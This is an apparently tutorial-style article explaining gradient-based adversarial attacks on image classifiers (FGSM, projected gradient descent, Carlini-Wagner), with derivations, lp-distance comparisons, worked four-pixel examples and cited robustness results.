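# Gradient-based adversarial attacks compared: FGSM, projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner

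## Adversarial examples and how the size of a change is measured

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately computed amount so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, a program adds faint noise to a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly. The photograph looks much the same to a person, but the classifier now mislabels it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives several reasons for studying such inputs. Some people profit when a spam or malware filter errs, so the filter's owners want to know how easily those people could cause an error. Others want to know how a model behaves in the worst case rather than on average, or how much machine perception still differs from human perception.

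Gradient-based attacks compute the change to the input from the model's derivatives. Three of the best known are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step; projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps and keeps the result within a limit; and the Carlini-Wagner attacks, which look for the smallest change that works. Comparing them requires a measure of the change's size, and the attacks do not all use the same one.

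### From scores to a gradient

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour image, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus either the highest logit among the other classes or the logit of one wrong class that the attacker has chosen. If the margin is below zero, the classifier gets the input wrong.

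A classifier with four grey pixels and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand. It gives class B a constant logit of 0 and class A the logit

g(x) = w·x + b, with w = (4, −2, 2, 1) and b = −1.6,

where w·x multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the products. Take an image of class A whose pixels all have the value 0.5, mid-grey on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Then w·x is 2.5 and g is 0.9. Because B's logit is 0, g is also the margin. Softmax gives class A a probability of 0.71, so the classifier is right, though not very confident.

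Cross-entropy loss is the usual measure of how wrong a classifier is on one input. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Here the loss is −ln 0.71, or 0.34. The loss approaches 0 as that probability approaches 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of its inputs. During training, a developer uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls on a fixed image. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises. In the example, the pixel gradient is −0.29 times w, or about (−1.16, 0.58, −0.58, −0.29). Darkening pixels 1, 3 and 4 or lightening pixel 2 therefore raises the loss, and pixel 1 has the most effect. In a deep network,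 backpropagation computes the pixel gradient as well as the weight gradient used in training. This linear classifier's pixel gradient points the same way at every image, but a deep network's can change direction as the image changes.

### The attacker's knowledge and goal

Computing a gradient requires access to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) assumes complete access to the architecture and parameters, which is enough to compute the gradient. This assumption is deliberately generous to the attacker, because a model that withstands a well-informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one.

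A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, and an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Because the choice of target affects the reported numbers, Carlini and Wagner give separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. In both kinds of attack, every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image. Optimisation researchers call this a box constraint.

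Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found such examples in deep image classifiers. For a given image and a chosen wrong class, they looked for the perturbation (the difference between the changed image and the original) with the smallest Euclidean length that would produce that class while satisfying the box constraint. This is hard to solve directly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong class, and searched over the weighting. They used box-constrained L-BFGS, which estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and keeps each variable within set bounds. This method produced an adversarial example for every image they tried. Others had deliberately fooled trained classifiers before. NIST traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters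 to 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding a gradient-based method in 2013.

### Three distances

Distortion is the size of the perturbation δ (delta), measured by a stated distance. The commonly used distances are lp norms. For most values of p, the norm raises the absolute change in each coordinate to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root.

The l0 distance counts the changed pixels. It doesn't limit how much each one changes, so a change with a small l0 distance leaves most of the image untouched but may add a few glaring specks. The l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a larger change in one place if changes elsewhere are smaller, and *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) notes that the l2 perturbations in its experiments can seem to gather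 on the salient parts of an image. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any one coordinate. Every pixel can change by up to that amount without increasing the distance, so the typical result is a faint texture over the whole image.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. Changing every coordinate by 8/255, which adds a slight grain to the whole image, gives an l2 distance of 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white, which changes all three colour channels from 0 to 1, gives an l2 distance of 1.73. These l2 distances are nearly equal, but the l-infinity distances are 0.031 and 1, and the l0 distances, counted in pixels, are 1,024 and 1.

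Reported distances also depend on the scale of the pixels. Ordinary digital images store each channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and many papers divide by 255 first, so a change of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale is a change of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Some papers use neither scale. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allowed changes of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They had first rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their 0.1 is not a tenth of the range from black to white. Szegedy and colleagues reported the root-mean-square change per pixel instead of the l2 length. Their figure of about 0.06 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, corresponds to an l2 length of about 1.7.

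An attack that exceeds the size limit can make a defence look weaker than it is. One attack paper reported near-zero robustness for a defence that combines a network's predictions at several image resolutions. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) argues that the attacks used changes well above the stated limit of 8/255, and reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% when the attacks stay within it.

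The l0 distance is ambiguous for colour images because each pixel has three channels. Carlini and Wagner count the pixels in which any channel differs. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, count the channels that differ. Changing all three channels of 96 pixels gives an l0 distance of 96 by the first convention and 288 by the second.

### How well the distances match human sight

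Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly, and Sen and colleagues tested lp norms on people. Participants raised the strength of a change to a photograph until they could just notice it. On a picture of a cat, one change altered the red channel at 288 random positions and another at 288 positions around the eyes. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size under every lp norm, so if any of these norms matched human sight, people would notice both at the same strength. The median participant noticed the random change at a strength of 62 on the 0-to-255 scale and the change around the eyes at 37. The study used only three photographs and kept 42 of its 68 participants after attention checks. It also let people look back at the original, which a real inspector may not have. Even so, the gap is wide, and the argument applies to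 every lp norm.

The lp distances can also overstate how noticeable a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people hardly notice a slight rotation or shift of an image, although it changes so many pixel values that the lp distance is large.

The common l-infinity limit of 8/255 permits changes that are small but sometimes visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares attacked images with their originals using LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference on which lower values mean greater similarity. Attacks at 8/255 averaged 0.067, compared with 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize and 0.006 for a near-lossless JPEG copy. On a minority of images, the attack was visible on close inspection. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports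 a similar 0.09 at 8/255, but 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. The note on multi-resolution ensembles reports that some successful attacks within 8/255 also changed the class that a person would see, which makes it doubtful that the model's answer was an error.

Researchers still use these distances because they are exact and anyone can recompute them. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers face no lp limit. They argue that a model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, but that success under the limit is much weaker evidence that a model is robust.

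### Two problems and the curve that joins them

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts gradient-based attacks into two families. Once a distance is chosen, attacks in the first family look for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit, while those in the second look for the smallest change that does a fixed amount of damage. Below, L is the loss, y is the correct class, and ε (epsilon) is the budget, the largest distortion the attack may use.

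| | Fixed-budget attack | Minimum-norm attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | maximise L(x + δ, y) | minimise the distortion ‖δ‖ |
| Condition | ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | the classifier does not assign y to x + δ |
| Pixel range | x + δ stays in [0, 1] | x + δ stays in [0, 1] |
| Examples | FGSM, PGD | L-BFGS, Carlini-Wagner |

For a targeted attack, the objective on the left is a low loss for the chosen class, and the condition on the right is that the classifier assigns that class.

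Papers that test attacks at a fixed budget usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Minimum-norm papers more often report the mean or median distortion. A curve of robust accuracy against the budget connects the two kinds of result. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal curve using each input's smallest successful perturbation. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs for which that perturbation is larger than ε. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when the budget is zero and cannot rise as the budget grows.

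A single run of a minimum-norm attack over the test set gives the whole curve, by counting how many of the distances it found lie below each budget. A fixed-budget attack has to be run repeatedly. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search over budgets to find the smallest one at which the attack succeeds on each input. Either way, the curve is an estimate that can overstate the model's robustness. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 0.1 proves that the smallest distance is at most 0.1, but a better attack might find one at 0.05.

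A single point on the curve can mislead. Suppose that the smallest adversarial changes to four test images have l-infinity sizes of 0.04 each for one model, and 0.02, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.1 for another. At a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the first model has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%. At 0.05, the first has dropped to 0% and the second still has 50%. Among real defences on CIFAR-10 under l2, Scionis and colleagues found 17 that moved at least five places in the ranking when the budget differed from the one used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of 22 recent conference papers on robustness nonetheless gave results for only one budget.

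### Exact answers for the four-pixel classifier

The smallest perturbation is usually impossible to compute exactly for a deep network, but a few lines of arithmetic are enough for the four-pixel classifier. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w·δ, so bringing the margin from 0.9 to the boundary at zero requires w·δ = −0.9. Any further step in the same direction produces the wrong class.

Under l-infinity, each pixel may move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the margin falls most when every pixel moves by the full ε, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9. Goodfellow and colleagues use the same identity in their analysis of linear models. The smallest sufficient ε is 0.9/9 = 0.1, and the perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), with an l2 length of 0.2. The formula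 also gives the worst-case margin for a fixed budget. With a budget of 0.05 that margin is 0.45 and the classifier is still right, but with 0.15 it is −0.45 and the classifier is wrong.

Under l2, a change of a given length lowers the margin most when it points directly opposite to w, and it then lowers it by that length times the length of w. The length of w is √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5, so the smallest change has length 0.9/5 = 0.18. The perturbation is −0.036 times w, or (−0.144, 0.072, −0.072, −0.036). Each pixel moves in proportion to its weight, so pixel 1 moves four times as far as pixel 4.

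Both results are cases of a general rule that, if the box constraint does not interfere, the smallest lp change that moves a linear classifier's input to the decision boundary is the margin divided by the lq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) uses the same pairing of norms to extend its analysis to general lp distances.

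That rule does not cover the l0 distance, but in this example changing one pixel is enough. Pixel 1 has the largest weight, and lowering it by 0.9/4 = 0.225, from 0.5 to 0.275, brings the margin to zero. Changing pixel 2 or pixel 3 by 0.45 would also work. Pixel 4 has a weight of 1, so it would have to drop by 0.9, to −0.4, which is outside the permitted range. The three changes that work all have an l0 distance of 1, so the table uses pixel 1, which moves least.

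| Perturbation | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity answer: (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 4 | 0.2 | **0.1** |
| l2 answer: (−0.144, 0.072, −0.072, −0.036) | 4 | **0.18** | 0.144 |
| l0 answer: (−0.225, 0, 0, 0) | **1** | 0.225 | 0.225 |

All three perturbations move the same image to the same boundary, but each is the smallest possible only under its own distance. Ranking them by l2 would put the l-infinity perturbation second and the l0 perturbation last, even though no attack could improve on either under its own distance.

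## The fast gradient sign method: one step of fixed size

The smallest l-infinity change to the four-pixel image moved every pixel by the same amount, each in the direction that lowered the margin. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, applies the same idea to deep networks. It treats the loss as linear around the original image, computes the best change for that linear function and adds it to the image in one step. This takes a single pass of backpropagation, whereas the L-BFGS method requires a new optimisation for every weighting it tries. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a fast method so that they could generate new adversarial examples throughout training.

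### Deriving the step

The attacker wants the perturbation δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible while no coordinate changes by more than ε. No formula gives the answer for a deep network, so the derivation replaces the loss with its first-order Taylor approximation at x:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇L · δ,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image. The first term is fixed, so only the second matters. It is a sum with one product per coordinate, the gradient there times the change there. An l-infinity limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the attacker can maximise each product on its own. Where the gradient is positive, the best change is +ε, and where it is negative, the best change is −ε. Together these give

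δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y)),

where the sign function returns 1, −1 or, for a gradient of exactly zero, 0. The approximate loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, add the last practical step, which is to clip any pixel that has left the valid range.

*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss after this step differs from the highest loss within the budget by an error of order ε². Halving a small ε therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. The proof doesn't establish how small ε must be for a particular network, and that depends on how sharply the loss curves.

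For the four-pixel classifier, the loss gradient has the signs (−, +, −, −), and each unit of ε lowers the margin by 9.

| ε | Changed image | Margin | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.34 | class A, correct |
| 0.08 | (0.42, 0.58, 0.42, 0.42) | 0.18 | 0.61 | still class A, so the attack fails |
| 0.10 | (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0.69 | on the boundary |
| 0.15 | (0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.35) | −0.45 | 0.94 | class B, so the attack succeeds |

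With a step size of 0.08, the attack raises the loss considerably but fails because the correct class still has the higher logit. With a step size of 0.15, it succeeds, but it changes every pixel by 50% more than is needed to reach the decision boundary.

In this example the margin is linear in the input, but the loss is not. The Taylor approximation predicts a loss of 0.55 at ε = 0.08 and 0.73 at ε = 0.15, so its error grows from 0.06 to 0.21 while ε nearly doubles. The direction of the step is still exactly right, because with two classes cross-entropy loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the change that lowers a linear margin most also raises the loss most.

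### The same derivation under l2 and l0

Under an l2 limit, ∇L · δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as the gradient, so the best step is the gradient scaled to length ε:

δ = ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) calls this the "fast grad. L2" method. It keeps the relative sizes of the gradient values, which the sign function discards. On the four-pixel image, a step of length 0.18 gives the same l2 answer worked out earlier.

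Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derive both steps from one formula. If v is the gradient and 1/p + 1/q = 1, the best change to coordinate i under an lp limit is

δᵢ = ε · sign(vᵢ) · (|vᵢ| / ‖v‖_q)^(1/(p−1)).

At p = 2 the exponent is 1, and each coordinate moves in proportion to its gradient. As p approaches infinity the exponent falls to 0, and every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by ε. As p falls towards 1 the exponent grows without limit, and only the coordinate with the largest gradient moves. Under an l1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker therefore puts the whole change into one coordinate. If several coordinates tie for the largest gradient, the attacker can divide the change among them in any proportion, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*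 (2019) points out.

The l0 case resembles the l1 case, but the formula doesn't cover it. An l0 limit restricts how many coordinates change but not how far each one moves, so only the pixel range keeps the linear approximation bounded. The most that coordinate i can add to the approximate loss is its absolute gradient times the distance it can still move in the direction that increases the loss. A one-step l0 attack that can change k coordinates therefore ranks them by this product and moves the top k as far as the pixel range allows. A coordinate that is already at its limit in that direction contributes nothing, even if its gradient is steep.

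In the four-pixel image, every pixel can move by 0.5 in either direction, so changing the pixels can reduce the margin by at most 2, 1, 1 and 0.5 respectively. If the attack can change only one pixel, it turns pixel 1 black and brings the margin to −1.1. On a deep network, a change that large can take the image far from where the gradient was accurate. The l0 attack by Papernot and colleagues therefore changes one pixel at a time and checks the effect of each change before choosing the next (described in Akhtar and Mian, 2018, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*).

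The choice of distance affects which one-step attack looks stronger. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) attacked a small convolutional network that classified 99.1% of its MNIST validation digits correctly. At equal l2 lengths, up to 4, the scaled-gradient step reduced accuracy significantly more than the sign step. The linear approximation predicts that order. On the four-pixel image, with an l2 length of 0.2, the sign step lowers the margin by 0.9 and the scaled gradient lowers it by 1.0. If the two steps had equal l-infinity size instead, the approximation would predict a larger effect from the sign step.

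The two steps can also look different. Goodfellow and colleagues displayed the sign perturbation for a classifier that separates 3s from 7s, and a person could not readily see that it was related to those digits. Lyu and colleagues applied the l2 step to digits and magnified it ten times. Part of a 2 disappeared so that it resembled a 7, a 3 gained strokes that made it an 8, and a 6 turned into a 5.

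### Aiming at a chosen class

The targeted form uses the loss for the chosen class t. The attacker wants to reduce that loss, so the step takes the opposite sign:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t)).

Wiyatno and colleagues compare the two forms to training. The untargeted step undoes some of what the model learned about the correct label. The targeted step resembles training on the image with the wrong label t, except that it changes the pixels instead of the weights.

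With two classes, the targeted and untargeted forms are equivalent, because lowering the loss for B is the same as raising the loss for A. With more classes, they can point in different directions. The untargeted gradient sums pushes towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their current probabilities, so the most likely wrong classes have the most influence. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, includes many breeds of dog, and an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, call such mistakes uninteresting and target the class that the model considers least likely, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. Their work on adversarial training at scale uses a one-step version of this attack and another that picks the target at random. It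 also includes a variant of FGSM that uses the model's predicted class in place of the true label, so the attacker does not need to know the true label.

### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM as part of an argument about why adversarial examples exist. Ordinary digital images discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a sensible classifier should ignore a change below that size in every pixel. A linear classifier can't ignore it if all the changes work together. If the model has n inputs and its weights have a mean absolute value of m, a step of ε along the signs of the weights changes the output by

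ε · m · n.

The l-infinity size of the change is ε regardless of the number of inputs, n, but its effect on the output grows with n. In the four-pixel classifier, the mean absolute weight, m, is 2.25 and n is 4, so a step of 0.1 changes the output by 0.9, which is the whole margin. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, so a step of 8/255 changes the output by 0.96 even if m is only 0.01.

Random noise of the same size changes the output far less, because its effects mostly cancel. If all 3,072 weights have a size of 0.01 and each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the average change in the output is zero and the typical change is about 0.017. The FGSM step changes the output about 55 times as much, which is roughly the square root of 3,072.

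The effect grows in proportion to n only if m stays the same as inputs are added. If the weights shrink so that the Euclidean length of the weight vector stays constant, m falls in proportion to 1/√n, and the effect grows only in proportion to √n. High dimension still helps the attacker in that case, but less than when m is fixed.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. Some early explanations had instead blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for example, leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for all others. If the whole network is close enough to linear over a short distance, a step designed for a linear model should cause it to make errors too.

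There is some direct evidence that networks behave almost linearly. Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's logit along the straight line from each of 1,000 test images to an adversarial example found by their own attack, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which is far from linear because it responds to how close an input lies to stored reference points. FGSM with ε = 0.25 still produced an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%.

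These results make it plausible that near-linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples, but they don't establish it as the main cause in deep networks. Five years later, Wiyatno and colleagues still considered the question open. One of the rival explanations they list is that networks rely on patterns in the training data that predict the label but are easily disturbed.

### The 2014 results

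In the best-known FGSM example, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 to change the classification of a photograph by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon". They explain that 0.007 matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. That bit is worth about 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the panda's ε is on a different scale. The example shows that a step this small can work, but one image doesn't show how often it does.

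On MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, to 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the changed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Combining twelve maxout networks into an ensemble helped little, with an error rate of 91.1% when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it used the gradient of one member.

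A step of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and people would notice it. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits easily.

Their clearest test used logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. The step is exact here, as in the four-pixel example, so no other perturbation within the same limit could have produced a higher error rate. The maxout network got 10.6% of the changed digits right, but FGSM might have missed adversarial examples for them. Its 89.4% error rate is therefore a lower bound on the highest error rate an attacker could cause within that limit.

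### What ε controls

ε fixes the largest change to any coordinate. It has no direct control over the number of coordinates that change or over whether the change is larger than necessary. A coordinate with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient, and only clipping or a gradient of exactly zero prevents a coordinate from moving by the full ε. In the four-pixel image, pixel 4 has a quarter of pixel 1's influence and moves just as far. Under l-infinity this costs the attacker nothing.

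FGSM's perturbations are large when measured by l0 or l2 distance. The attack typically changes nearly every pixel, so its l0 distance is close to the maximum. If all n coordinates move by the full ε, the l2 length is ε√n. For MNIST's 784 pixels and a step of 0.25, that is 7. Szegedy and colleagues' figure for L-BFGS corresponds to a length of 1.7, about a quarter of that, but the two attacks were run on different networks, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Clipping also reduces FGSM's l2 length on MNIST, because a step that would darken an already black pixel has no effect.

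The attacker chooses ε in advance, so FGSM does not minimize it, even under l-infinity. With ε set to 0.1, FGSM uses the full 0.1 even on an image that needed only 0.02. Carlini and Wagner describe the method as designed for speed rather than minimal perturbations. The attack can also fail, because increasing the loss does not always move the image across a decision boundary.

### Searching for a smaller ε

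A simple search over ε turns FGSM into a rough minimum-norm attack. The attacker computes the sign vector once, at the original image, and then tries different values of ε along that direction. Each trial needs only a forward pass to find the predicted class. Carlini and Wagner used such a search to include FGSM in their comparison of distortions, and recorded a failure if no ε produced the target class.

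On the four-pixel image the search approaches 0.1, the true minimum. Huang and colleagues give a formula that replaces the search by treating the model as linear. For each wrong class, it divides the gap between that class's score and the correct class's score by the l1 norm of the difference between their gradients, and the attacker takes the smallest result. With logits as the scores, this gives 0.9/9 = 0.1. Huang and colleagues use softmax probabilities instead, which gives about 0.114 because the probabilities are not linear in the pixel values, though this model's logits are. The attack would still succeed, but with 14% more change than it needs. The formula also requires a gradient for every class, while FGSM requires only one.

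The search explores only one direction, which is a weakness on a deep network. Wiyatno and colleagues note that the perturbation it finds may not be the smallest, since a different pattern of signs might reach a boundary sooner.

The other weakness is that a larger ε can fail where a smaller one succeeded. The sign vector is computed from the gradient at the original image. The gradient may change further along the line, so continuing in the same direction can raise the margin again. Suppose the margin is −0.1 at ε = 0.03, 0.2 at 0.06 and −0.3 at 0.12. A binary search between 0 and 0.12 tries 0.06 first, and because the attack fails there, it continues upwards and never finds the success at 0.03. Searching upwards from 0 in fine steps is slower but would find it.

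Goodfellow and colleagues saw little of this when they followed one MNIST digit along its FGSM direction. The logits of their maxout network were nearly piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong answers persisted over wide ranges of ε. On ImageNet, accuracy did not fall steadily as ε grew. In their study of training at scale, Kurakin and colleagues applied the one-step attack towards the least likely class to an ordinary Inception v3 network. On the 0-to-255 scale, its accuracy was 30.8% at ε = 2, 27.2% at both 4 and 8, and 29.5% at 16. The test used 50,000 images, so the network must have correctly classified at least 1,150 images at 16 that it got wrong at 8.

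In their physical-world study, Kurakin and colleagues report that an FGSM step of 2 roughly halved the accuracy of the same type of network. Accuracy then stayed about level up to a step of 32 and fell almost to zero by 128. At 128 the noise had made the images unrecognisable to people too, so the errors at that size are weak evidence about the effect of small perturbations.

If the model's accuracy under attack rises when the budget grows from 8 to 16, the rise comes from a limitation of the single step, since every change allowed at 8 is also allowed at 16. An attacker with a budget of 16 can also try several smaller steps and keep any that succeeds. The attack's success rate then can't fall as the budget grows, as long as the attacker tries every step size used at smaller budgets.

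## Projected gradient descent: repeated steps inside a distance limit

If the loss surface is curved within the distance limit, FGSM's single step can skip past a smaller change that would have worked. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each one and moves the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, came to PGD from the defender's side. They wanted weights θ that keep the average worst-case loss small:

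min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack on one image. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. A model trained against a weak attack may resist only weak attacks, so the inner problem needs a good solution. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because Mądry and colleagues describe it as projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

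### The algorithm

Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α, and the number of steps and restarts, then proceeds as follows.

1. Add to each coordinate of the original image a random number between −ε and ε, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every coordinate by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
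4. Project the result onto the ball of permitted changes, which means replacing it with the nearest image within ε of the original.
5. Clip any pixel that has left the range from 0 to 1.
6. Store the new image if it is the best so far.
7. Repeat lines 2 to 6 for the chosen number of steps, repeat the whole procedure from new random starts, and return the best image from all the runs.

Writing Π for lines 4 and 5 together, one update is

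x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

Each step uses the gradient at the current image x⁽ᵗ⁾. The formula printed by Mądry and colleagues uses the gradient at x, their symbol for the original image. Read literally, it would repeat the same signs at every step, so an attack that began at the original image would move in a straight line to the FGSM result. Most descriptions of the attack write the update with the current image, including *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a study of the paths PGD takes.

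Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. A run of 20 steps with five random starts therefore computes 100 gradients, while FGSM computes one.

### Projecting onto the ball

Under an l-infinity limit, the projection clips the change to each pixel to the interval from −ε to ε. In their physical-world study, Kurakin and colleagues combine this clipping with the limit on pixel values in one formula. On the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel that starts at 250 with an ε of 16 may take any value from 234 to 255. If a step would raise it to 260, the formula sets it to 255.

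The l2 limit applies to the whole perturbation at once, so the projection shortens the perturbation and keeps its direction:

δ → δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂).

The projection depends on which distance is limited. For example, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has an l2 length of 0.5. With a limit of 0.25, the l2 projection halves it to (0.15, 0.2), while the l-infinity projection gives (0.25, 0.25), which changes the 3-to-4 ratio between the coordinates. The step also depends on the distance, and under l2 the attacker usually scales the gradient to a step of length α. The projection for an l0 limit keeps only a fixed number of changed pixels.

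Clipping to the pixel range after an l2 projection keeps the perturbation within both limits but can leave some of the allowed distance unused. Suppose the first pixel in this example starts at 0.9. It can rise by only 0.1, so clipping turns (0.15, 0.2) into (0.1, 0.2), which has a length of 0.224. The perturbation within both limits that is nearest to the unprojected one is (0.1, 0.229), which uses the full 0.25. This problem doesn't arise under l-infinity, because both limits apply to each coordinate separately.

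### A case where the single step fails

On the four-pixel classifier, PGD does no better than FGSM. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so every step moves the image in the same direction, and with enough steps PGD reaches the same image as FGSM. PGD has an advantage only when the margin is a nonlinear function of the pixels.

Suppose that an attacker may change two coordinates by d1 and d2, each by up to 0.2, that there are two classes, and that the margin is

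0.05 − d1 + 20(d2 − 0.05)².

The margin starts at 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Raising d1 always lowers it. Raising d2 lowers it until d2 reaches 0.05, after which the squared term grows again. At the original image, raising either coordinate lowers the margin, so FGSM raises both by the full 0.2. The margin is then 0.05 − 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.30, three times its starting value, and the attack fails.

PGD with a step size of 0.05, started from zero so that the result is easy to check, takes the following path.

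| Step | (d1, d2) | Margin | Direction of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.10 | (+, +) |
| 1 | (0.05, 0.05) | 0 | (+, 0) |
| 2 | (0.10, 0.05) | −0.05 | (+, 0) |
| 3 | (0.15, 0.05) | −0.10 | (+, 0) |
| 4 | (0.20, 0.05) | −0.15 | |

After the first step, the gradient in the second coordinate is zero, so d2 stays the same while d1 increases to its limit of 0.2. No permitted change gives a margin below −0.15, because d1 can't go any higher and the squared term can't be negative.

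A search along FGSM's line would also have succeeded here, though narrowly. Steps between 0.05 and 0.10 bring the margin below zero, with a minimum of −0.0125 at a step of 0.075. Projected gradient descent can leave that line because it recomputes the gradient.

### The earlier basic iterative method

Kurakin and colleagues had already repeated the FGSM step in 2016, calling it the "basic iterative method". Like PGD, it uses the gradient at the current image and clips after every step, but it starts at the original image. The path in the table above also starts there, so it is strictly a run of the basic iterative method. Kurakin and colleagues' attack on the least likely class repeats its steps in the same way. The two names have since become less distinct, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, apply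 the name PGD to runs from either starting point.

The basic iterative method starts at the original image, so it never moves if the gradient there is exactly zero. A random start will probably land where the gradient is not zero. Starting from the same image also gives the same path every time on an ordinary network, so repeating the attack cannot find anything new.

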